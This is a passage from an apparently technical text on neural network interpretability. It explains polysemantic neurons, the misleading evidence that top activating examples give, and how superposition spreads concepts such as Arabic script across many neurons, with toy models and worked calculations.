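Newer labelling methods try to describe the whole mixture of texts that activate a neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts at several high percentiles of a unit's activation, groups them by meaning and writes a separate description for each group. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also cluster what activates a neuron, then repeatedly check each description against the neuron's activations and revise it. They report that this uncovers polysemanticity that a single pass misses. Either method should do better than one label per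 neuron, but clustering cannot recover a concept that is missing from the sampled texts.

### How a mixed neuron can look clean

Top examples can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a neuron that responds to many things look as if it responds to one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in a random set.

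Neuron 221's top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from a collection of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common. Across the four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

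Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists of top examples, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But the figure for random directions in the activation space was 82%. A readable list is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, because arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce readable lists about as often.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the four collections occupy different regions of the activation space, so each has a different kind of sentence at its extremes. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so those farthest out in a given direction tend to resemble one another whatever the direction represents. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and the six who took part differed widely in how often they found one.

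These neurons were coordinates of BERT's final-layer state for a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They aren't the direct output of an element-wise nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect their axes to be special than there is for MLP neurons, and random directions might do worse in an MLP layer. The illusion does occur in MLP layers, though. Gurnee and colleagues describe an MLP neuron in a model with 70 million parameters for which 16 of the top 20 examples, out of 10 billion tokens, were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron is also active on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases, so the top examples alone would wrongly suggest that it is a detector for a rare piece of German.

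The same weakness affects labels that language models write. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from those that had scored at least 0.8 in the original evaluation (about the top 0.6%). On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences that fitted its description, and only half of the sentences that activated it fitted the description. The original scores were based on only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues point out that five random texts will almost never test a rare part of a description. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only when one of the five contains "2001".

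*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used this kind of objection to test 18 scoring methods. The test started with a correct set of labels for a concept and either deleted half of them at random or added as many false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. When a method used only strongly activating inputs, the false labels never lowered the score, because such a method can't distinguish "pet" from "animal" for a neuron that responds only to pets. Correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample but failed when half of them were the neuron's most strongly activating inputs. Most of the failures came from rare concepts. In simulations of the added labels, all but one of the methods detected the change when the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal for Arabic script, which appears in 0.13%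 of tokens.

Reading examples from a neuron's whole activation range helps only partly. When Bricken and colleagues' rater did this, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form even a hypothesis about what it represented. The method revealed a mixture but didn't identify what was in it. Learned features also need to be checked across their whole range. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows one that looks like a nuclear weapons feature at its strongest activations, while weaker ones concern international conflict more generally.

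### Correlation, ablation and probes

Searching for the neuron most correlated with a concept avoids the problem of small samples, because a computer can compare each neuron with the concept on every token. With 40 million tokens, a correlation of 0.16 is far too large to be due to chance. The on/off neuron from the illustration is informative about Arabic. When it is on, the probability of Arabic rises from 0.13% to 2.6%, and when it is off, the token is certainly not Arabic. The search would find this neuron, but the match would be too weak to justify naming the neuron after the script.

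The search also requires something to correlate the neurons with. Bricken and colleagues could run it because they already had the learned feature and a formula for recognising Arabic. Someone who starts with the neurons and no list of concepts can't use the search to discover that they should look for Arabic.

Ablating a single neuron has little effect on a distributed concept because each neuron carries only a small part of it. On the two-neuron sheet, setting neuron 1 to zero moves a token of concept A from (3, 4) to (0, 4). A's strength falls from 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, a loss of 36%. The lost fraction is the square of the neuron's coefficient in the concept's direction, so a neuron with a coefficient of 0.1 accounts for 1%. The damage also affects very little text. If an ablation raised the model's loss on Arabic tokens by 8% from a typical starting value, the loss over the whole dataset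 would rise by about 0.01%, so an analyst would have to measure Arabic separately to notice.

A small effect from ablation doesn't show that a concept is distributed, though. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that appeared to be dedicated to French, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, and presumably many of them help with French.

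A large effect can be misleading too, because removing a polysemantic neuron damages everything it contributes to. Haider and colleagues found that ablating the neurons most important to one concept also made their models worse at others. They reduced this side damage by up to 25 percentage points by changing the neurons only when their values fell in the range typical of the target concept.

A probe can combine many weak signals. Suppose that several neurons each behave like the one in the illustration, and that their activity on other text is independent. The chance that the token is Arabic is 2.6% when one of them is on, 35% when two are on, and 92% when three are on. Real neurons won't be independent, but Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case. Three neurons in one layer are all active on the phrase "social security", and each also responds to various unrelated phrases, sometimes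 more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

A probe can find a distributed concept if someone has thought of the concept and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, which is why it could find the Arabic feature without anyone specifying it in advance.

Needing several neurons to detect a feature doesn't prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with one clean neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe for living female soccer players would do badly with any one of these neurons and well with all three, although none of them is polysemantic. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that earlier probing studies found many kinds of information in activations, and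 they urge caution in drawing conclusions from its presence alone.

### The argument in premises

The case against neuron-by-neuron analysis can now be written as an argument:

1. The model represents the concept and uses it in its predictions.
2. The concept's direction doesn't match any single neuron.
3. The analyst examines neurons one at a time.

Therefore, the analyst misses the concept.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the three premises. The base64 feature matches no neuron, yet base64 strings are easy to notice among the examples for neuron 470. For the conclusion to follow, the concept must also be a small or weak part of whatever activates each neuron, as Arabic is in the illustration. A concept could satisfy all three premises and still be visible if it were common enough, or if it accounted for nearly all the examples in some band of a neuron's activation range. Better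 sampling, or text from more varied sources, could therefore make a particular concept visible even when all three premises hold.

The claim that the model uses the concept would fail if ablating the learned feature didn't change predictions on the relevant text. It would also be in doubt if the same method found the same feature in a transformer with shuffled weights, since the feature would then reflect the text rather than anything the model had learned. A probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the concept. Huang and colleagues also distinguish the concepts a model encodes from those it uses. They test for use by replacing a neuron's value with its value on a different input and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

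To refute the claim about direction, someone would have to find a neuron that tracks the concept about as closely as the learned feature does. A fair search would include neurons that become less active when the concept is present and, in a deeper model, would cover every MLP layer. It would also test narrower versions of the concept, since a neuron might respond only to the first bytes of Arabic letters. If two or three neurons together tracked the concept that closely, the premise would still be strictly true, but the concept would be far less hidden than the word "invisible" suggests.

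The premise about the analyst is a claim about how researchers work, so evidence of what they do could refute it. Researchers don't have to read neurons one by one. They can rank neurons by how differently they behave on different languages, train probes on groups of them, or trace circuits in which many neurons act together. If that is how researchers usually analyse neurons, the argument is sound only against reading neurons individually, which few of them rely on.

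## Polysemantic neurons and why they arise

Neuron 489, the closest match to the Arabic script feature, responds to many languages besides Arabic. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called **polysemantic**. This mixing makes concepts hard to see in single neurons.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which called them "multifaceted". In 2017, Olah and colleagues helped to popularise the observation with a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists usually call the phenomenon mixed selectivity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites neurons that Dreyer and colleagues later found in the image classifier ResNet50. One was highly active on lipstick and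 on wild boars, and another on combination locks, clock faces and tall birds that walk on the ground. The second neuron's response to locks and clocks could reflect a single concept, since both have round dials with numbers, but that concept wouldn't include the birds.

### When two responses count as unrelated

Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour associated with both. The second condition is causal, and it excludes neurons that respond to a concept without influencing the related behaviour.

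A one-layer model almost always meets this condition. Apart from the rescaling step, an active neuron in such a model changes the logits in the same proportions regardless of what activated it. A neuron that is active on both Korean text and HTTP requests therefore promotes the same tokens in both places. Other parts of the model must cancel its effect on tokens that don't fit the context, unless those tokens are already too improbable to matter.

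The harder problem is deciding which concepts are distinct. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and they don't require it to match any category that people can name. By that standard, navy and sky blue are distinct concepts, and a neuron for blue would be polysemantic. Other definitions therefore require a polysemantic neuron's concepts to be unrelated. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a clear case in which one neuron responds to two features that vary independently and do not interact in the process that generates the data, though real concepts seldom meet these conditions.

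The best-known example comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An experimenter can check whether the neuron is detecting a shared visual property, such as two round shapes side by side, by testing whether it also responds to other objects with that property. If cat faces and car fronts share no such property, the neuron is responding to two separate concepts.

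Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer language model that responds to a longer list of inputs: academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The description "anything but ordinary English prose" fits three of these but doesn't clearly fit the dialogue. The neuron is polysemantic by any of the definitions above.

Neuron 489 is a harder case, because "non-English text" could be one broad concept. That concept would be useful to a model trained mostly on English, since non-English text makes many English words less likely. Bricken and colleagues instead see several narrow concepts sharing the neuron. They point out that languages are essentially mutually exclusive, so they can share neurons with little risk of confusion. The independence test can't decide between these two interpretations, because a text in Russian is usually not also in Korean, so the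 two are not independent.

The neuron's effects on the next token are more informative. A neuron for non-English text in general should promote tokens from many languages. Neuron 489 promotes Russian and Korean tokens but does little to promote Arabic ones. This favours the narrow reading, although a neuron for a broad concept learned mainly from the more common languages might have similar effects.

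### Mixed neurons without superposition

One explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If a layer has more features than neurons and every feature affects at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. Superposition therefore guarantees some polysemanticity, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it.

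Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example with two neurons and two features, each of which starts with its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees puts feature A along (0.71, 0.71) and feature B along (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back recovers both exactly.

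*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity in general to this freedom to change coordinates. That explanation works well where a model has no privileged basis, but it explains less in an MLP layer, where the neurons form one.

ReLU also restricts what rotated features can look like. If two features only raise the values of neurons, their directions can't share a neuron and still be at right angles, because every shared neuron adds a positive amount to their inner product. At least one feature has to lower some neuron relative to the offset, as B lowers neuron 1. The Arabic script feature shows that real features do this, since its three largest coefficients are negative. So rotation could produce some of the mixtures in MLP layers, but the architecture doesn't make this inevitable.

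### Why a mixed neuron can predict better

Bricken and colleagues identified a cause of polysemantic neurons that remains even when superposition is impossible. An example is a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines the next token. The model's loss on an input is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

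Suppose the neuron is on only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty a quarter of the time, at no loss. For the rest, it can only give the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82 .$$

With a mixed neuron, which is on for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two equally likely tokens. Its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is lower than with the clean neuron.

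A and B produce exactly the same neuron value, so neither the model nor a dictionary trained on that value can separate them. This example therefore does not involve superposition. Arabic script in the one-layer model is different, because the full set of neurons does distinguish it from other text.

The mixed neuron gives a lower loss because it carries more information. Without a neuron, the loss would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The neuron lowers it by the entropy of its on/off state, which is largest when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron that is on a quarter of the time lowers the loss by 0.56, compared with 0.69 for one that is on half the time.

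A polysemantic neuron's advantage grows as features become rarer. With 100 equally common features, a neuron dedicated to one of them lowers the loss by about 0.06, while a neuron that is on for any 50 of them lowers it by 0.69. A clean neuron can give a lower loss than a polysemantic one if its feature is common enough. If A is present half the time and the other three features a sixth of the time each, a clean neuron for A gives a loss of 0.55, while a neuron that mixes A and B gives 0.61. Arabic script, at 0.13% of tokens, is far too rare for a clean neuron to do better.

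This calculation helps to explain why forcing a model's activations to be sparse during training did not make its neurons readable. Bricken and colleagues had hoped that this would prevent superposition, and they expected the models to predict less well but have neurons that people could interpret. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, which requires patterns spread over several active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

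A layer of 512 neurons under this restriction can distinguish only 512 kinds of context. It could reserve 511 neurons for one rare concept each and use the last for all other text, but that last neuron would carry almost no information about most tokens. The model predicts better if it divides text more evenly among the neurons, and each neuron then covers many concepts. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic. The one-neuron example shows that the training objective can favour neurons that mix concepts, but it doesn't prove their more general claim. Later attempts at monosemanticity make a model's weights sparse instead of its activations.

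Whether training favours mixed neurons depends on the loss function. Suppose we score the same toy model by the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. Splitting the probability evenly among three tokens gives a loss of 2/3, so the clean neuron has an average loss of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Splitting it between two tokens gives a loss of 1/2, so the mixed neuron does equally well. Bricken and colleagues note that the clean solution can even have a lower squared error when some features matter more than others. Sparse autoencoders, unlike language models, are trained on squared error, so their units don't face the same pressure towards mixtures.

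### Mixtures that arise by chance

Polysemantic neurons can also appear when a model has neurons to spare. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. A network starts with random weights, so each feature happens to have one neuron that responds to it slightly more than the others do. Training amplifies this response. If training also favours sparse activity, that neuron becomes the only one that represents the feature. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both responses.

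Such coincidences are more common than one might expect, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, each pair of features has a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same neuron. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we should expect about $n^2/(2m)$ of them to start on the same neuron.

In the toy model for this effect, about half of the collisions remain after training. In these collisions, one feature makes the neuron's value positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output then removes the interference, so training does not separate the features. With 256 features, the model predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still about four in a layer of 4,096.

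Two properties of the toy model limit what we can learn from it about language models. Its neurons can take negative values, unlike neurons read after a ReLU. Each training input also contains only one feature, so the network never has to represent two colliding features at once. Unrelated concepts rarely appear together in real text, but even occasional overlap would create some pressure during training to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues found that both regularization (a penalty that discourages large values) and noise in the neurons can produce polysemanticity. They call for research into how much performance a network would lose by avoiding it.

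### When the inputs share a word

Haider and colleagues list tokenization as another cause, because a token that is only part of a word or character can mean different things in different contexts. For example, a neuron that responds to the byte `\xab` would be active on both the Arabic ث and the Latin ë. Someone looking only at the surrounding text would see a puzzling mixture of languages, although the neuron responds to a single byte.

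A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about both lending and rivers might combine two concepts, or it might respond only to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using 407 ambiguous English words. They compared the activity of MLP neurons on pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, and on pairs that used different words with the same meaning. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the activity overlapped more for a shared word than for a shared meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

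Standard measures of polysemanticity don't account for neurons that respond to the same word in different senses. In a dataset of ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic contained the same word. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers, a correction they consider conservative. Even so, shared words seem to account for a modest part of the problem, and they can't explain a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean.

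### Rating neurons and learned features

Polysemantic neurons are hard to count because someone has to judge whether a neuron's examples belong together. In the blind comparison for the one-layer model, Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the 2023 study, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 learned features and neurons. His scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating texts and the tokens that the feature or neuron promoted. Bricken and colleagues considered intervals scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. The median interval scored 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

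A gap this large is unlikely to come from small inconsistencies in the scoring, but the only rater had helped develop the method being tested. The researchers also excluded 460 of the 4,096 learned features because they were never or almost never active. And a score of 0 doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because a rater would also have no hypothesis for a neuron that represented a single concept people have no name for.

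A second test replaced the human rater with Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude first wrote an explanation of each unit from texts that activated it. Using only that explanation, it then predicted whether the unit would promote a particular token. Half of the tokens were among those the unit promoted most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons.

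### Overlap between concepts

More recent studies count how many neurons different concepts share. Using labelled datasets, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) lists the 80 units with the highest average activation for each label. It then divides the number of units that appear on all the lists by the number that appear on at least one. Its "neurons" are again coordinates of the hidden state between layers, not MLP neurons.

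For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the language model Gemma-2-2B, about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 units, and lower still in one with 65,000 units. The model's hidden state has about 2,300 coordinates, so four random lists of 80 would almost never share even one. For 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, nearly 9% of the model's top neurons were on all 14 lists.

The lists can overlap even when the shared neurons are not polysemantic. A neuron that is highly active on nearly every word will appear on all the lists without representing any of the concepts. Lists can also overlap because their labels are closely related. Haider and colleagues found that positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of the most active 30% of neurons in GPT-2. Two random sets of that size would share about 30% by chance, and positive and negative film reviews have much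 in common.

Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of values that each unit takes for different concepts. Their score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they are completely separate. For the encyclopedia categories, it averaged 0.41 in the model, 0.62 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.68 in the larger one. The autoencoders' units distinguish the concepts better, but the scoring rule favors them somewhat, because any unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1. In a sparse dictionary, this could include units that are active on just a few examples.

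Both measures suggest that autoencoders reduce mixing but don't eliminate it. Ait Hou and Hwa similarly found that 18–36% of the learned features active on their ambiguous words didn't distinguish the words' senses. They interpret these features as detectors of word forms, but this is not always convincing. One of their examples responds to 232 different ambiguous words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly represent the form of any one word.

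*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the mixing that remains. An autoencoder has to reconstruct activations accurately with few active units, and when two features are often present together, combining them lets it use one fewer unit. This benefit depends on how often the features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present on half of inputs will coincide on a quarter of them. Merging therefore helps an autoencoder most when concepts often appear together, whereas a language model's neurons can most safely combine concepts that almost never do, such as Russian and Korean.

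## How superposition spreads a concept over many neurons

In **superposition**, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. The overlap causes **interference**, meaning that an active feature also changes the readings of the features it overlaps with. But superposition lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over several neurons.

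### Six scripts on four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to represent six scripts. With one neuron per script, it could represent only four. If two scripts shared a neuron and used no others, the model couldn't tell them apart. The model can distinguish them if each script uses a different pair of neurons, because scripts that share one neuron then differ in the other. Four neurons form six pairs, enough for all six scripts.

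| Script | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hebrew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyrillic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tamil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron responds to three scripts. Neuron 1 has the value 1 for Arabic, Cyrillic and Tamil alike, so its value alone can't identify any of them. But a later part of the model can identify the script that uses neurons $i$ and $j$ by computing

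$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i + h_j - 1).$$

On Arabic text, the activations of neurons 1 and 2 add up to 2, so the Arabic readout is 1. Cyrillic, Greek, Tamil and Korean each share one neuron with Arabic, so their sums are 1 and their readouts are 0. Hebrew shares none, so its sum is 0, and ReLU turns the resulting −1 into 0. The readouts are exact for every script as long as the text contains only one script.

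Without the −1 in the readout, Arabic text would also produce readings for four absent scripts, each half as strong as the reading for Arabic. Negative weights can replace the −1. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)/2\big)$ is 1 on Arabic and 0 on the other five scripts, because it subtracts the activity of the neurons outside Arabic's pair.

Suppose Arabic and Hebrew are both present. All four neurons have the value 1, so every pair adds up to 2 and all six readouts detect their script. The readouts with negative weights make the opposite error and detect no script. No readout could identify the two scripts from these values, because Cyrillic with Greek and Tamil with Korean produce the same four values.

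This happens even though Arabic and Hebrew share no neuron, which puts their directions at right angles. Shi and colleagues describe a similar collision among three directions spaced evenly around a plane. They are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they add up to zero, so having all three features present looks the same as having none. Well-separated directions therefore don't guarantee that a model can read every combination of features.

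A single neuron gives an analyst a much weaker signal than the readouts receive. If the six scripts are equally common and every token belongs to exactly one, each neuron is on for half of the tokens. Its correlation with a script it helps represent is $\sqrt{1/5}$, or about 0.45. The two neurons of a pair together identify their script perfectly.

With only four neurons, Arabic would still be easy to notice, since it makes up a third of the tokens that activate neuron 1. But 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. If each pair represented a different concept, all equally common, each neuron would respond to 511 concepts. A neuron's correlation with any one of its concepts would be about 0.04, and that concept would make up 0.2% of the tokens that activate the neuron. The readouts would still be exact whenever only one concept was present.

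### Why languages can share neurons cheaply

The six-script code fails only when scripts appear together, so the error from sharing depends on how often that happens. Shi and colleagues calculate this error for two features stored in one dimension. Each feature is either present or absent, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. The readout $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers the second. If both are present, $h$ is zero and the readouts miss both.

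If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, both are present with probability $p^2$. The expected squared error from sharing is then $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent has an expected squared error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At 0.13%, the frequency of Arabic script, sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 385.

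If the two features never occur together, sharing causes no error, however common they are. Scripts come close to this because each letter belongs to only one script. A dictionary page might contain both Arabic and Hebrew, but at different tokens. Features that track the surrounding text rather than the current letter could still be active together there, so interference is rare but still possible. This helps explain how a neuron like 489 can respond to several languages without much harm to the model's predictions.

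### What training does when dimensions run out

These codes are designed by hand, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would learn to share dimensions on its own. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so they used artificial data in which every feature was known. Each input $x$ is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

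The network compresses this list into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same direction to recover the feature. Training minimizes the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ matters. The researchers could vary sparsity and importance and look at the directions the network learned.

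In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. With no sparsity, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger networks, the least important of the stored features were the first to share dimensions.

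A version without the final ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for its loss:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum gets smaller as the network represents more features. The second sum is the interference, which grows with every overlap, positive or negative. In this linear network, the interference from an extra feature always cancels or outweighs the benefit of representing it. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative reading into zero. So opposite pairs are the first form of sharing to appear.

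The pentagon also has positive overlaps, which are harder to remove. If one feature is active at 1 and all the directions have length 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two farther features read −0.81. The ReLU removes only the negative readings. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 readings, but it also lowers the active feature's reading, so the directions have to be longer to compensate.

For example, if each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the active feature reads 1 and the rest read 0. But a feature present at half strength then reads 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used a milder version of this compromise, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions.

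Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon 2/5. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions. They thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The argument about neurons needs only the more basic result, that sparse features end up sharing dimensions.

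### Why rare concepts lose their own neurons

With three features and two dimensions, two of the features have to share a dimension. Suppose the features are equally important and independent, and are present on 20%, 1% and 0.13% of inputs. When two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, the expected error is twice the probability that both are present. This is 0.000026 if the two rarest features share, and 0.00052, twenty times as much, if the most common feature shares with the rarest. The best choice is therefore to give the most common feature its own dimension.

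A feature's frequency and importance both affect whether and how a network stores it. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Each network either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, and small changes in sparsity or importance could switch the outcome abruptly. In the five-feature pentagon, making one feature rarer moved the other directions closer to it. When that feature became rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

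A model can therefore leave out a rare concept altogether. Superposition applies to concepts that are useful enough to keep but not common or important enough to get a dedicated neuron. Arabic script is plausibly one of these, since it is rare but identifying it greatly narrows down the next token.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* reports a related threshold in its toy model. A feature can receive a fraction of a dimension only if its kurtosis, a measure of how much its variation comes from rare extreme values, is above 3. A yes-or-no feature passes if it is present on fewer than about 21% of inputs. Arabic script would have a kurtosis of about 767. The result applies to that model's loss function, but most concepts in text are so rare that they would pass by a wide margin.

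### Adding neurons to the toy model

The network described so far has no real neurons, because its hidden layer is linear and therefore has no privileged basis. It is a better model of the residual stream or of word embeddings than of an MLP layer.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. This makes the axes matter, and many features lined up with single neurons. With ten features and five neurons, the best solutions changed from neurons that each represented one feature to polysemantic neurons as the data became sparser, and some networks contained both. A feature in superposition typically used a particular set of neurons, as in the six-script example.

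But rebuilding the input doesn't require a nonlinearity in the hidden layer. When the researchers gave the hidden neurons a bias, it grew large enough during training to keep every neuron positive, where a ReLU changes nothing. They needed a task that required the nonlinearity, so they chose computing absolute values.

Each feature could now be negative, and the network had to output $|x_i|$. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, one feature takes two dedicated neurons. A network with 40 neurons could therefore handle 20 features this way. The researchers gave it 100 features of decreasing importance. When the data were sparse, the network shared neurons among features and approximated the absolute value for more features than it had neurons.

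The neurons for the most important features tended to respond to one feature each. Many others had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its primary feature, so superposition can produce neurons that respond to several features but appear to respond to only one in their top examples.

The network reduced the errors from sharing neurons by making the interference asymmetric. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_A - \tfrac12 x_B)$ and contributes its value times ½ to A's output and times 2 to B's. When A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron outputs 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. When B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron outputs 0.5, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. A second neuron pushes B's output strongly down whenever A would cause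 the large error, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. Looking at either neuron alone would give a poor idea of how the network computes $|x_B|$.

### How many directions fit in a layer

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. To see this, we can choose random directions in 512 dimensions by tossing a coin to set each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt{512}$ or $-1/\sqrt{512}$. The overlap between two such directions is the average of 512 independent values of +1 or −1. These mostly cancel, so the overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, in size.

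Large overlaps are very unlikely. The chance that the overlap between two random directions exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. If we want $N$ directions, there are about $N^2/2$ pairs that could go wrong, so an arrangement with no overlap above $\varepsilon$ must exist for $N$ up to about

$$e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For 512 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.3, this guarantees about 100,000 directions. With a limit of 0.2, it guarantees only 167, fewer than the 512 directions that can be exactly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the same limit of 0.2 allows about $6 \times 10^{17}$. The number of directions grows exponentially with width, but only if the model can tolerate some overlap. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives the minimum possible value of the largest overlap between any two directions. The dictionary that contains the Arabic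 feature has 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, so at least one pair must overlap by 0.041 or more.

Reading the features back is harder than fitting their directions in. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, random overlaps of 0.044 typically add up to an error of about 0.2. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that must handle every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to $k$. In both cases, the required width depends much less on the total number of possible features than on the number active at once.

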